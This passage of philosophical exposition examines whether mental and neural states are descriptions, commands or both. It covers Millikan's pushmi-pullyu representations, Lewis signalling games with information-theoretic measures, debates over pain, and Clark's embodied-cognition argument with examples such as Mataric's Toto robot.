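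Reflexes, too, can involve either triggers or directive representations. If a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the tap stretches a muscle, a sensory nerve excites motoneurons, and the leg kicks. The signal in the sensory nerve produces the same kick whether or not kicking would achieve anything, so the signal is a trigger. But suppose an itch on a frog's back activates a circuit in its spinal cord that brings the frog's foot to the itchy spot from wherever the foot starts. A state of that circuit could be a directive representation on Ward's account, even though the response is automatic.

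### How different must the behaviours be?

The criterion would be worthless if any difference between two behaviours were enough. A motoneuron connects with its muscle at several places, so one could say that it has several ways of making the muscle contract. One could also say that a heart beating 80 times a minute behaves differently from one beating 90 times a minute. Motoneurons and heartbeats would then be representations after all. Ward points out that theories of perception have the same problem. If an object counts as a new stimulus whenever it moves a millimetre further away, even very early sensory states are independent of any particular stimulus.

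She sketches two replies and admits that each has a problem. The aims of the explanation might determine which behaviours count as different, and most scientists have no reason to distinguish between contractions by where the nerve released its chemical. But then a state would be a representation only relative to an explanation. Alternatively, two behaviours might count as different only if the state's consumer treats them differently. One would then have to say what treating them differently means, and the answer might be circular.

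Ward's reason for adopting the criterion suggests another reply. She wants to explain how a system achieves an outcome despite changing circumstances, so the alternative behaviours should be ones that compensate for a change. A monkey uses different fingers because an object is awkwardly shaped, but a motoneuron that releases its chemical at one place instead of another is not compensating for anything. This reply works less well for the heart, which does compensate by beating faster when the body needs more oxygen.

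Another objection is that the criterion conflicts with scientific practice, since neuroscientists often speak of "motor commands" even when a state cannot produce flexible behaviour. Ward accepts this and considers it a strength of her view. She cites surveys in which scientists were often unsure when to describe brain activity as representing something, and argues that they need clearer criteria. The surveys mostly concerned sensory states, though she suspects scientists are more uncertain about other kinds. The surveys are good evidence that usage is unsettled, but they do not show that her criterion is the right way to settle it.

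### Commands that are tightly linked to behaviour

Many philosophers hold an apparently opposite view, that a state is more directive the more tightly it is linked to behaviour. They often model representation as a game in which a sender observes the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who then acts. The signal is a command if the receiver always responds to it in the same way, and a description if the response also depends on other things.

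Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, state a version of this view in terms of information. They suggest that a state has directive content if it is more informative about behaviour than about the world, and descriptive content if the reverse is true. One standard measure is mutual information,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, measured in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains on average once Y is known.

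Suppose an apple is in view half the time and a monkey is hungry half the time, independently of the apple. State P occurs whenever the apple is in view. State C occurs whenever the apple is in view and the monkey is hungry, and the monkey reaches for the apple exactly when C occurs. P carries 1 bit of information about the apple and roughly 0.31 bits about whether the monkey reaches, so it counts as a description. C carries roughly 0.31 bits about the apple and 0.81 bits about reaching, so it counts as a command.

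Ward replies that such views only classify states already assumed to be representations. If a tight link to behaviour were enough to make a state a representation, the heart would count as giving orders to the blood. Martínez and Barlassina do not claim that such a link is enough. They leave open whether carrying information is enough for content, and they treat their principle as a fallible guide. Some disagreement remains over motor programs, which they give as an example of states with directive content. Ward would call a motor program a trigger if it always produced exactly the same movement in the same way.

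She also suggests that the two views may be compatible if the tight link is to an outcome. The monkey might reach with either hand, depending on where the apple is, so C would determine that the monkey reaches but not which hand it uses. A philosopher who explains content by biological function could then say that a directive representation has the function of bringing about its outcome, whereas Ward requires only that it contribute causally. The appeal to function also excludes side effects, an advantage she does not mention. Every grasp tires the monkey's hand a little, whichever fingers it uses, but tiring the hand is not the function of the state that causes the grasp.

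### Commands and judgements of value

A state that makes a rat press a lever might be an instruction to press it, or it might describe pressing it as valuable. In *Directive Content*, Butlin (2021) observes that philosophers have given little attention to what determines which kind of content such a state has. He argues that the case for the Liberal View of directive content, which might seem to be the default, is less conclusive than it first appears, and that there is much to be said for an alternative, the Strict View.

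If the rat presses the lever and no food comes, it has carried out the instruction to press, but the description of pressing as a way to get food was false. Ward's criterion does not distinguish the instruction from the description, because either could lead the rat to press the lever with its left paw, its right paw or its nose.

The same question arises about pleasure and pain. On one view, a backache evaluates the condition of the back as bad. Martínez has instead defended the view that it is a command to get less of the damage. Martínez and Barlassina argue that pleasant and unpleasant states are commands because they are much more informative about behaviour than about the world, and occur closer to where behaviour is produced than to where sensory information comes in. But an accurate judgement of an action's value might have both features too. An animal would have to combine information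 about the world with information about its needs to form the judgement, which would then predict what the animal did next. Martínez and Barlassina respond to a similar worry by pointing out that their opponents regard evaluations as a type of description, so evaluations should have the features typical of descriptions unless someone can explain why they are an exception.

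## States that describe and direct at once

Some representations may be both descriptions and commands. Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that has a head at each end.

When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks to it. Suppose, as Millikan does, that natural selection preserved the call only because it has this effect. Then the call is directive and means something like "come here now and eat". But coming helps the chicks only if there is food, so the call is also descriptive and means something like "here's food now". The two contents can fail separately. If the hen calls when she has found only a pebble and the chicks come, they have obeyed the command but the description is false.

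A honeybee's dance similarly shows other bees where the nectar is and where to fly. There is evidence that bees have maps in their heads, and that the dance first makes a bee mark the nectar on its map. Millikan argues that if the bee uses the mark only to fly to that spot, then the mark is a pushmi-pullyu representation too. She adds in a note, however, that a bee does not follow a dance that indicates a spot where it has previously found a large body of water. The bee's other knowledge can apparently stop it from following the dance, so the dance may be less directly linked to action than the hen's call.

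Millikan also counts perceptions of what the psychologist James Gibson called affordances, or opportunities for action, as states that both describe and direct. Someone who sees a gap in a hedge sees both the layout of the hedge and a way through it. Millikan thinks that representing a possible action is directive because it would be pointless if nobody ever acted on the representation. This doesn't seem to follow, since street maps would also be pointless if nobody ever followed them, yet they describe routes without directing anyone to take them.

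Millikan's human examples include intentions. A woman who intends to go to Leeds on Tuesday has an internal state that will guide her to the station. When a friend suggests dinner that Tuesday, she also needs to know where she will be. Millikan thinks it would be wasteful for the brain to store this information twice, so she suggests that one state does both jobs. The state directs the woman to go to Leeds and also describes her as going there, so its two contents coincide.

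Sentences can also have both functions. "We don't eat peas with our fingers" tells a child both what people do and what the child should do. If the chair of a meeting says "The meeting is adjourned" and the members go on to debate three more motions, the chair's sentence was true in one sense but not in another. Millikan explains this by giving the sentence two truth conditions. One is that the right person says it at the right time, which happened. The other is that the proceedings end, which is also what the sentence directs the members to bring about. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, extends the idea to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, and argues that they are pushmi-pullyu representations too. On this view, an embedding describes the kind of context in which its word occurs.

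### Why the hen's call is not a conjunction

Millikan thinks pushmi-pullyu representations, such as the hen's call, are more primitive than pure descriptions or pure commands. She therefore rejects analysing the call as "there is food here" plus "come here".

Her reason is that beliefs and desires are useful only in combination. The belief that there is an umbrella in the closet is useless to someone with no goals, and the desire to stay dry is useless without some belief about how to do it. A system has to combine the two in a practical inference, which takes it from a goal and a fact to an action. A chick that simply responds to the call doesn't need this more sophisticated ability, but it would need it first if the call were a conjunction of a description and a command.

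A conjunction of a description and a directive also differs from a pushmi-pullyu representation because its parts can be used separately. A person who hears "there is food by the barn, so go there" can remember the first part and ignore the second. A chick that had just eaten would have a separate description if it could store the food's location and return the next day, but not if it could only come when the hen called. The rats in Tolman and Honzik's maze had stored information but did not run efficiently to the end until they found food there, so the information was probably not a pushmi-pullyu representation.

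Intentions fit this account less well. The woman going to Leeds can infer from the fact that she will be away that she must decline the invitation, so she already has the inferential abilities that pushmi-pullyu representations are supposed to make unnecessary. Millikan's case for including intentions therefore relies instead on the efficiency of storing one state rather than two, and whether brains save storage in this way is an empirical question.

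### Artiga's argument that every representation does both

Millikan's view is attractive partly because it suggests where pure commands came from. Evolution may have begun with states that both described and directed, and later separated the two functions. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that combining Millikan's view of pushmi-pullyu representations with teleosemantics, which explains content by biological function, rules out this separation.

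Beavers slap the water with their tails when danger approaches, and other beavers escape. Artiga's argument, applied to the slap, goes as follows:

1. A state is a representation if and only if it stands between a producer and a consumer that have the right functions. The slap stands between the beaver that makes it and the beavers that hear it.
2. Any such state has two features. Some condition has to figure in the explanation of how the consumer has succeeded in the past, and the state has the function of making the consumer produce certain effects. For the slap, the condition is danger and the effect is escape.
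3. A state describes the condition that explains its consumer's success. So the slap means that there is danger.
4. A state commands the effects that it has the function of producing. So the slap also means "escape".

It follows that every representation both describes and directs. Since the premises concern what it is to be a representation, this holds for every possible representation, not just those that exist. Yet Millikan says that beliefs only describe and desires only direct. If Artiga is right, her theory rules out both kinds of state, so it cannot explain how they arose. He points out that teleosemantics could instead adopt what he calls the Simple Account, on which simple signals only describe.

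The natural response is that a belief about an umbrella is not meant to produce any particular effect. Artiga quotes Millikan and the philosopher David Papineau saying that a state has no directive content if it is not dedicated to particular behaviours. To show why this does not help, he imagines that when beavers hear a slap, some hide, some run away, some guard the burrow, and some attack the predator. The slap still means that there is a predator, because all of these responses are useful only if there is one. But to identify this common condition using the theory, we must first specify which responses count. Artiga concludes that the slap has the function of producing that set of responses, and so, by premise 4, it commands them.

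He adds that limiting premise 4 to states with particular effects would still leave pure commands unexplained. Any state that commands an effect also depends on some condition for its success, and under premise 3, the state also describes that condition. By this reasoning, "buy butter" would also mean that there is butter in the shop.

The step from a set of effects to a command is the weakest part of the argument. The belief about the umbrella can contribute to countless actions and inferences. Artiga allows that the directive content of such states may be much less determinate than that of simple signals. But a command to do at least one of so many things would be almost impossible to disobey, so it is hard to see what the belief directs anyone to do.

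Millikan has replied that Artiga misunderstands her position and omits central features of it that conflict with his conclusion. Her 1995 paper is already stricter than premise 4, since it requires a directive representation to guide its consumers as a blueprint does. The hen's call meets this requirement because the place where she calls determines where the chicks go. Nothing about the umbrella belief corresponds to one particular action in this way. Desires need a matching defence against premise 3. A desire to stay dry may succeed because there is an umbrella in the closet or a bus shelter nearby, so it has no obvious single condition to describe.

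Even if these replies fail, the notion of a pushmi-pullyu representation might be worth keeping without Millikan's theory of content. It helps to explain how simple organisms adapt their behaviour to their surroundings without drawing inferences. If her theory cannot accommodate it, that may be a reason to revise the theory. This defence is plausible, but it gives little support to Millikan's claim that human intentions and sentences are pushmi-pullyu representations, because humans do draw inferences. It also makes Ramsey's challenge harder to answer, since a state that takes no part in inference is at best a borderline representation.

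### Lewis's signalling game

David Lewis developed a model in *Convention* (1969) that produces signals of this ambiguous kind without relying on Millikan's theory. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) introduces the model with Lewis's example of the lanterns in Boston's Old North Church. The sexton can see how the British army is coming but cannot organise the defence. Paul Revere can, but he can see only the church tower. They agree on one lantern if the army comes by land and two if by sea.

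In the simplest version there are two states of the world, two signals and two acts. The sender follows a rule σ that assigns a signal to each state, and the receiver follows a rule ρ that assigns an act to each signal. Both receive the payoff

U(wᵢ, aⱼ) = 1 if i = j, and 0 otherwise,

where wᵢ is the state and aⱼ is the act. They do best if σ gives each state its own signal and ρ turns each signal into the right act. Lewis called such a pair of rules a signalling system. There are two of them here, because the lanterns would work equally well if the sexton and Revere swapped their meanings.

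Lewis assumed that the players were rational, but Brian Skyrms later showed that signalling systems can also evolve by natural selection or emerge through simple learning. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) describes a learning model that uses urns. The sender has an urn for each state, containing a ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing a ball for each act. The sender draws a ball at random from the urn for the current state and sends that signal. The receiver then draws a ball at random from the urn for that signal and performs that act. If the act suits the state, each player returns the ball to its urn and adds another of the same kind. Otherwise, they only return the balls. Successful choices become more likely over time, and the players can come to communicate perfectly without understanding anything.

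One lantern could mean "they are coming by land" or "defend the land route", and nothing in the game favours either reading. Franke (2012) says in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* that the meanings that evolve in these games seem to be hybrids of assertions and directives. Lewis noticed this and suggested that the difference depends on who has more discretion. The signal is indicative if Revere can weigh the news against other things he knows, and imperative if the sexton works out what Revere should do and Revere simply does it.

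### Two attempts to separate reports from orders

Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, builds Lewis's suggestion into the signaling game. Besides choosing a signal or an act, each player chooses whether to deliberate. Deliberation here can be any process that turns information into an output. A signal counts as imperative in the state where the players succeed only if the sender deliberates and the receiver acts immediately. It counts as indicative in the other state, where they succeed only if the receiver deliberates and the sender does not.

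Huttegger's examples come from animals. When vervet monkeys hear the alarm call for leopards, they usually run up trees at once, so the call might be imperative. When they hear the call for snakes, they stand on two legs and look around, so that call might be indicative. California ground squirrels seem to have one alarm call for predators on the ground and another for predators in the air. But they sometimes use the "air" call for a ground predator that is already close, and the "ground" call for a bird that is still far away. The calls make more sense if the "air" call means "act now" and the "ground" call means "there is a predator about".

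In Huttegger's simulations, strategies that earned more than the average payoff became more common. The population always reached one of the two outcomes in which the players communicate perfectly and the right player deliberates. He then relaxed the payoffs so that players who deliberated at the wrong time sometimes had partial success. About 80 per cent of runs still reached one of these outcomes. In the rest, one player always deliberated and the other never did, so all the signals were of the same kind.

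Kevin Zollman objected in 2011 that Huttegger's signals still carry perfect information about both the state and the act. Zollman thought an indicative should carry perfect information only about the state, and an imperative only about the act. His own model, which Chen describes, has one sender and two receivers who have to do different things. For example, the sender could be a lookout and the receivers two hunters. If the deer runs left, the first hunter should chase it and the second should wait, and if it runs right, they should swap roles. The lookout could shout "left" or "right" to both, or signal "chase" to one and "wait" to the other.

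If someone overhears "left" without knowing which hunter will respond, they learn where the deer is but not whether the hunter will chase or wait. If they overhear "chase", they learn what the hunter will do but not where the deer is. This seems to be the right distinction, but it holds only if we ignore who receives the signal. The first hunter chases exactly when the deer is on the left, so for that hunter alone, either signal carries perfect information about both the deer's location and the hunter's action. Zollman's solution therefore may not help with an internal state that has only one consumer.

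In Chen's model, a signal can have two parts. One describes a feature of the world, and the other shows whether that feature alone is enough to determine what the receiver should do. Chen interprets the signal as imperative if it is, and as indicative if the receiver must also consult something that only it can see. The same descriptive part can appear in both kinds of signal, much as "the door is closed" and "close the door" are both about a closed door. Chen acknowledges that someone could interpret the second part as another description of the world.

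### What information in bits can and cannot distinguish

Martínez and Barlassina suggest that commands carry more information about behaviour than about the world. We can test this on Lewis's game, assuming that all the states are equally likely.

If the sexton and Revere never make a mistake, the uncertainty about the army's route is 1 bit before the signal and zero afterwards. The signal therefore carries 1 bit about the state, and for the same reason it carries 1 bit about the act.

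Now suppose the army may come by land or sea and by day or night, which makes four possibilities. The sexton has a signal for each, but Revere has only two responses, defending the road or defending the shore. The signal carries 2 bits about the state, since it identifies one of four possibilities, but only 1 bit about the act.

Finally, suppose there are two routes and two signals again, but fog makes the sexton wrong a quarter of the time. The uncertainty that remains once Revere sees the signal is

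H(S | M) = −(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) ≈ 0.81 bits,

where S is the state and M the signal. The signal carries 1 − 0.81 ≈ 0.19 bits about the state. Revere still follows it exactly, so it carries 1 bit about the act. The table adds a case in which the sexton sees clearly but Revere's messengers confuse a quarter of his instructions.

| Case | Bits about the state | Bits about the act | Suggested content |
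|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 1 | 1 | Neither predominates |
| Four states, two acts | 2 | 1 | Descriptive |
| Foggy night | 0.19 | 1 | Directive |
| Careless messengers | 1 | 0.19 | Descriptive |

The last two verdicts are hard to accept. Fog makes the sexton a worse observer without putting him in command, and careless messengers do not turn an order into a report. In these cases the measure detects only noise. In the four-state case nothing is random, but Revere ignores the difference between day and night. If no consumer ever uses that difference, a theory that derives content from use would probably exclude it from the signal's content.

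A better measure would separate noise from discretion. An observer who knows only that the monkey sees an apple cannot be sure whether it will reach, but one who also knows whether it is hungry can. Then H(A | M, K) = 0, where A is the act and K is whatever else influences the receiver's choice. For the careless messengers, H(A | M, K) stays at 0.81 bits, because nothing else Revere knows explains their mistakes. One could test the sender the same way, by checking whether its goals explain why its signals do not simply follow the state of the world. This would bring the measure closer to Lewis's idea of discretion.

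But even this measure would not capture direction of fit. When the sexton makes a mistake in the fog, he may have given a false report that Revere believed, or an unwise order that Revere obeyed. All the probabilities are the same on both interpretations, but the interpretations differ over what went wrong. Frequencies alone do not determine what a signal was supposed to do; that depends on some further fact, such as the function that explains why the signalling arrangement persists.

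### Pain as a report or a command

Applying these games to the inside of an organism raises another difficulty. Planer and Godfrey-Smith point out that not everything that happens after a signal is part of its receiver, and that neurons create new patterns of activity as well as passing signals on. The parts of a brain also have no beliefs and desires of their own, unlike the sexton and Revere. A sender's discretion may therefore be a concept that applies only loosely to some internal signals.

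Pain is an important test case because it seems to both give information and demand action. On the indicative view, the pain of a sprained ankle describes the ankle as damaged or disturbed. Coninx contrasts this with the imperative view, on which pain is a bodily command to act in a certain way. In *Pain as Reasons*, Martínez gives such commands the form "See to it that...", followed by a condition about bodily damage.

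Klein (2023) discusses a builder who jumped down onto a nail. It went through his boot and he was in severe pain, but it had passed between his toes without injuring his foot. Klein thinks that the builder saw the nail and came to believe he was badly hurt, even though his foot was sending little sign of injury. On the indicative view, his pain was a false report. On the imperative view, it was a command to protect his foot, which he could have satisfied by keeping his weight off it, even though the foot did not need protecting. Both views can explain how his pain went wrong, so the case does not decide between them.

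Martínez and Klein (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, use a model based on Lewis's game to argue that the content of pain is mainly a command. An invented example shows how such a model could support their conclusion. Suppose an animal's leg is injured half the time and, independently, the animal can safely rest half the time. It feels pain only when both conditions hold, and it rests the leg exactly when it feels pain. The pain carries about 0.31 bits of information about whether the leg is injured and 0.81 about whether the animal rests it. The difference arises because the system that produces the pain also takes account of whether resting is safe, rather than from noise. By Lewis's criterion, that system has the discretion, so the pain looks like a command.

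A defender of the indicative view could reply that the pain describes an injury that the animal is in a position to rest. The pain also carries 0.81 bits about that condition, so the asymmetry disappears. The result therefore depends on which conditions the model includes as candidates for what pain describes. Saying that pain is about injury alone requires a reason from outside the model, such as evidence about what the relevant brain systems evolved to detect.

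Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward raise a different objection to views on which pain commands people to deal with their bodies. They argue that pain also motivates people to get rid of the pain itself, which a command about the body does not explain. Martínez (2021), in *Imperative Transparency*, agrees that such a command does not explain this motivation, but denies that it is part of pain's own force. He argues that pain motivates people to deal with threats to the body, and that this account better fits introspection and research on pain avoidance. He also thinks naturalistic theories of content can easily explain commands about the body, but have more trouble with a pain that refers to itself. His view can allow for an apparent counterexample, someone who takes a painkiller and keeps walking on a sprained ankle, if the desire to be free of pain is a further state that the pain causes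 and not part of what the pain commands.

A further problem for both views is that pain may have more than one function. De Luca-Noronha and de Souza Campos (2025) note in *Expanding Evaluativism* that pain may prevent potential harm as well as signal actual damage. The word "predominantly" in Martínez and Klein's title leaves room for some descriptive content, and on Millikan's account pain could have both descriptive and directive content. An animal protects whichever paw is sore. Like the hen's call, its pain varies with a location and makes its behaviour vary to match. If the animal can use its pain only to protect the paw, the pain is a good candidate for a pushmi-pullyu representation. A person, by contrast, can also tell a doctor where it hurts, and the doctor can use that information to find a fracture.

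## Clark's argument against dividing perception, cognition and action

An internal state may connect a situation directly with a response, much as the hen's food call does. If many internal states work this way, it may be a mistake to begin by dividing the mind into parts that perceive, think and act. Andy Clark argues that it is a mistake in his book *Being There* (1997). In its opening pages, he suggests that we think of brains as "controllers for embodied activity", which he says means abandoning "the idea of neat dividing lines between perception, cognition and action" (quoted in Hooker 1998, a review also titled *Being There*).

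In *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, Clark (1998) calls the view he opposes isolationism. On this view, the world is only a source of inputs and a place to act, and the body only receives the inputs and carries out the actions. Early processing turns the inputs into an inner model detailed enough for the system to solve most problems using the model alone. Clark gives Marr's theory of vision as an example. He thinks a system with such a rich model could in effect "throw away" the world. Drayson's *What is action-oriented perception?* explains that the philosopher Susan Hurley calls much the same picture the "classical sandwich", with thought as the filling between perception and action.

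Clark does not set out his argument in numbered steps. The following reconstruction combines the opening pages of the book with the 1998 paper:

1. Brains are controllers of embodied activity.
2. Cheap cues, body-centred codes and repeated looking often make a rich inner model unnecessary.
3. In the cases that scientists understand best, the state that registers the situation also sets the response.
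4. So there is often no point at which perception ends and action begins.
5. So the division into perception, cognition and action is a poor default for explaining minds.

Clark states his conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In the book's opening pages he calls for abandoning the dividing lines, but in *Where Brain, Body and World Collide* (1998) he says only that the old distinctions "may sometimes obscure, rather than illuminate" how perception, thought and action affect one another. Saidel (1999), in *Andy Clark Being There*, observes that Clark alternates between supporting radical claims and advising caution about them. The claim that the division is a poor default falls somewhere between Clark's stronger and weaker statements.

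### Brains as controllers

When Clark says that brains are controllers, he is rejecting the idea that the brain first solves a problem by pure thought and then uses the body to carry out the solution. His example is a robot arm that fits small parts together and often misses by a tiny amount. Engineers could add feedback loops that detect each miss and make the arm try again at a slightly different angle, but it is cheaper to mount the arm on rubber joints, so that the parts jiggle into place. Someone who studied only the arm's computer would find no part of the program that solves this problem.

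Clark also sees evidence in the brain that it evolved to control a body. Marc Schieber and Lyndon Hibbard found that when a monkey moves one finger, neurons are active across most of the brain area that controls the hand. Neuroscientists had previously thought that a separate cluster of neurons controlled each finger. Moving one finger precisely even takes more activity than some movements of the whole hand. Schieber's explanation is that grasping branches and fruit with the whole hand evolved first, so the brain has to hold the other fingers back to move just one.

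This makes it plausible that control is the brain's oldest function, but a brain could also control a body by building a detailed model and reasoning about it. Drayson points out that evolution may have favoured perception both because it guides action and because it provides information for thought. Saidel adds that perceptual abilities that evolved to detect a few important things also let us notice many unimportant ones. The claim about control therefore supports Clark's conclusion only together with his other premises.

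Hooker largely agrees with Clark but thinks this part of his account lacks a theory of autonomy. Clark often uses the term "autonomous agent", but says little more than that such an agent can survive, act and move in real time in a fairly realistic environment. For Hooker, an autonomous system has to obtain what it needs to keep going, such as energy and materials for repair, through cycles of perception, action and feedback. He thinks intelligence develops from this, because such a system has to anticipate the results of its actions and adapt what it does. Clark's robots are not autonomous in this sense. Herbert, for example, collects soft-drink cans in a laboratory, but the cans do nothing to keep it running. Hooker thinks the "turtle" that Grey Walter built in the 1950s came closer, because it could find a power source and recharge its batteries.

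In his reply, published with the review, Clark admits that he did not analyse autonomy and says that Hooker's proposal seems a good way to do it. But he doubts that it will distinguish cognitive systems from other systems, because some simple insects and perhaps even some plants may meet Hooker's conditions.

Clark's case against the three-part division does not need a theory of autonomy, but the claim that controlling states are commands needs something like one. If Herbert's gripper closes on empty air, it has failed only relative to the purpose of collecting cans, and that purpose comes from Herbert's designers. Hooker's account could explain how a system comes to have its own standards of success, as biological function does in Millikan's theory.

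### Looking again instead of building a model

The main evidence that rich inner models are often unnecessary comes from animate vision, an approach that the computer scientist Dana Ballard set out in 1991. It holds that the task of vision is to guide behaviour in real time with as little computation as possible. Someone looking for their bright yellow coffee cup can search for a patch of yellow without working out the shape of everything on the desk. They can register the cup's position relative to their own body, which is what they need to reach for it. If they later need to know which way the handle points, they can look again.

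Ballard and his colleagues argue that eye movements can even replace some internal symbols. In computing, a pointer is a stored item that a program uses to find other data. A program might use one to link "bright yellow" with "top left of the scene". Clark explains that looking at the cup can do the same job. The neurons connected to the fovea, the high-resolution centre of the retina, then carry information about that location, and a grasping routine can follow the rule "do it where I'm looking". Ballard and his colleagues call such bodily orientations deictic pointers. They compare the world to a computer's memory, and a shift of gaze to a change of memory address.

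Clark cites experiments in which experimenters altered a picture on a screen during the viewers' saccades, the rapid jumps of the eyes from one point to another. Most people failed to notice even large changes, such as a shrub replacing a tree, unless the experimenters had told them what kind of change to watch for. In 1967 Alfred Yarbus also showed that people's eyes take different paths across the same picture depending on their task, such as judging the ages of the people in it or guessing what those people have been doing. Clark concludes that we collect visual details when we need them. This makes us seem to have the whole scene in our heads, just as a shop that reorders each item as it sells seems to have huge stocks.

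Yarbus's result is direct evidence that people look for what their task requires. The unnoticed changes are harder to interpret. People might miss them because they never built a detailed model, or because they build a new one at each glance and don't compare it with the last. The experiments on unnoticed changes are therefore stronger evidence against a detailed record that lasts from one glance to the next than against detailed models in general.

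Sometimes a single visible quantity is enough to time an action. Clark, in *Embodiment*, discusses Lee and Reddish's explanation of how a diving gannet closes its wings just before it hits the water. A patch of water of width s at distance d takes up an angle θ of roughly s/d in the bird's view. If the bird approaches at a constant speed v, the angle grows at the rate sv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

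θ / (dθ/dt) = (s/d) / (sv/d²) = d/v,

which is the time left before impact. The width of the patch cancels out, and the bird needs no separate estimate of its height or speed. A falling bird speeds up, so the ratio somewhat overestimates the time left, but the bird could still close its wings whenever the ratio drops to a certain value.

This part of Clark's argument is strong partly because it is modest. Clark claims only that rich models are often unnecessary, and researchers in animate vision still posit small internal stores of information, such as one that links a person's car keys with the kitchen table. Simple cues are also less flexible than a full description, since searching for yellow would not help someone find a white cup.

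### A map that is also a controller

Clark's best example of a state that both registers a situation and sets a response is the map in Toto, a mobile robot that Maja Mataric built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Toto has a compass and a ring of sonar sensors, which measure the distance to nearby surfaces. Mataric describes Toto's three-layer control system in *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (1990).

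The lowest layer consists of reflex-like rules that together make Toto follow walls and other boundaries. The middle layer detects landmarks from Toto's movements and sensor readings. For example, if Toto keeps moving forward while the sonar readings on both sides stay short, it registers a corridor. Clark stresses that Toto stores the movement and the readings together, so its record of the corridor includes how it moved there.

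The top layer builds the map. In *Environment learning using a distributed representation* (Mataric, 1990), the map is a graph in which each node stands for a landmark and links connect it to neighboring landmarks. Each node is a group of simple machines that run in parallel with all the others. Because every node can check the current landmark against its own record at the same time, Toto takes no longer to locate itself on a large map than on a small one.

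Toto finds routes by spreading activation through the graph. Suppose it has travelled in both directions round a loop of five equally spaced landmarks, a, b, c, d and e, and is now at a. Someone tells it to go to d. Activation spreads from d to its neighbours, c and e. From e it reaches a directly, but from c it has to pass through b. The activation that arrives first has come along the shortest route, so Toto should go through e. The map stores the relation between a and e as the motor signals that previously took Toto from one to the other, so Toto can produce those signals again.

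The design has no separate planner that reads the map and turns it into instructions. Mataric (1992) writes in *Integration of representation into goal-driven behavior-based robots* that it "removes the distinction between the control program and the map". The tests lasted two months and included more than 40 trials in a cluttered office, according to a chapter also called *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots*.

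Clark uses the robot Toto to explain the difference between action-oriented and action-neutral representations. An action-oriented representation registers a situation in a form that already specifies a response. If the representation is action-neutral, the system has to do more work before it can act, but many different routines can use the same information. For example, a robot that used an ordinary floor plan, which is action-neutral, would have to plan a route and then convert it into movements. Clark describes Toto's knowledge as both descriptive and prescriptive, and cites Millikan's account of pushmi-pullyu representations.

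But Toto's map is less like the hen's call than this comparison suggests. Any known landmark can be the goal, and the record of a corridor specifies which movements lead where. Toto makes those movements only if they are on the way to its current goal. If it cannot reach the goal, it updates the map and looks for another route. A blocked corridor would be no reason to change a set of commands, since it would only leave one of them unsatisfied, but it is a reason to correct an inaccurate description. So although the map is written in terms of movements, Toto uses it largely as a description of what those movements achieve.

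Another of Clark's examples is an artificial crab devised by the philosopher Paul Churchland. The crab has one map of the positions it can see and another that controls where it reaches, with point-to-point connections between them. When food appears on the visual map, the connections make the crab reach to the right place without any planning. The example shows that a system can act without a stage of thought in the middle, but not that seeing and reaching are the same process, since each has its own map.

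### Mandik's broader definition

For Clark, action-oriented representations always both describe the world and direct action. Mandik (2005), in *Action-Oriented Representation*, requires only that at least part of their content be a command, so a signal commanding a muscle to contract counts even if it describes nothing. Mandik explains the content of such states by their function. Many philosophers say that a state can represent something if its function is to be caused by that thing. Mandik adds that a state can also represent something if its function is to cause that thing.

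Mandik wants to explain how actions contribute to what a creature perceives. A creature with a light sensor on each side can locate a lamp by comparing the two readings. A creature with only one sensor can swing it from side to side and compare readings taken at different times, but it needs to keep track of where the sensor was pointing. It could do so with feedback from its muscles or a copy of the commands it sent to them.

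Mandik built a Lego robot called Tanky Jr. to test both methods. One version had touch sensors that detected when the light sensor had reached either end of its swing. The other relied instead on a record of its own commands. Both versions found their way to a spot of light equally well. Mandik concludes that copies of commands can supply part of the content of perception. In his simulations of evolving creatures, however, those that received copies of their commands did not consistently do better than those with only a food sensor. He suggests that the creatures needed a memory to compare two readings.

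The robot is good evidence that perception can use the motor system's output, but the command and its copy have different functions. If the motor jams after the program commands a swing to the left, the command is unsatisfied, while the copy, which the program uses as a record of where the sensor is, is inaccurate. This is like Anscombe's shopping list again, with the motor in the role of the shopper and the program that compares the readings in the role of the detective. Mandik says that the copy inherits its content from the command, but that does not explain why the two fail in different ways.

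### Drayson's distinction between mechanism and content

Drayson argues that Clark conflates two claims about perception. The first, about mechanisms, is that the processes involved in perceiving overlap with, or are closely tied to, those that control action. The second, about content, is that perception presents the world in terms of possible actions, so that a person sees a mountain as climbable. She quotes Clark's statement that action-oriented representations "simultaneously describe aspects of the world and prescribe possible actions" (*Being There*, p. 49). In her view, neither Clark nor Michael Wheeler, who defends a similar notion, explains why representations with action-oriented mechanisms should also have action-oriented contents.

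She then argues that the reasons for one claim tend to undermine the reasons for the other. Suppose two internal states both represent the same mountain, but one leads the climber to set off and the other does not. The difference in what they cause already explains the difference in behaviour, so we need not add that one has the content "climbable". Suppose instead that we have independent reason to think people perceive climbability itself. It is then unclear why an internal state must be tied to a motor process to have that content, or even why perception must involve internal representations at all, which James Gibson denied.

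Drayson allows that someone may find an argument that connects the two claims, and Millikan's theory provides one. If the way a consumer uses a state determines its content, then a state whose only use is to produce a certain response may well have that response as part of its content. Clark cites Millikan approvingly, so he could adopt this premise. But he would then rely on a disputed theory of content and have to answer Artiga's argument that the theory implies that every representation is directive. Drayson is right that the engineering alone does not settle the matter.

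Drayson's discussion of affordances helps identify a further problem with Clark's phrase "prescribe possible actions". Perceiving that a mountain could be climbed is weaker than feeling invited to climb it, which is weaker than feeling that one must. Only the stronger readings involve anything like a command. Toto's map fits the weakest reading best, since it specifies movements that Toto could make.

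### Whether perception has an end point

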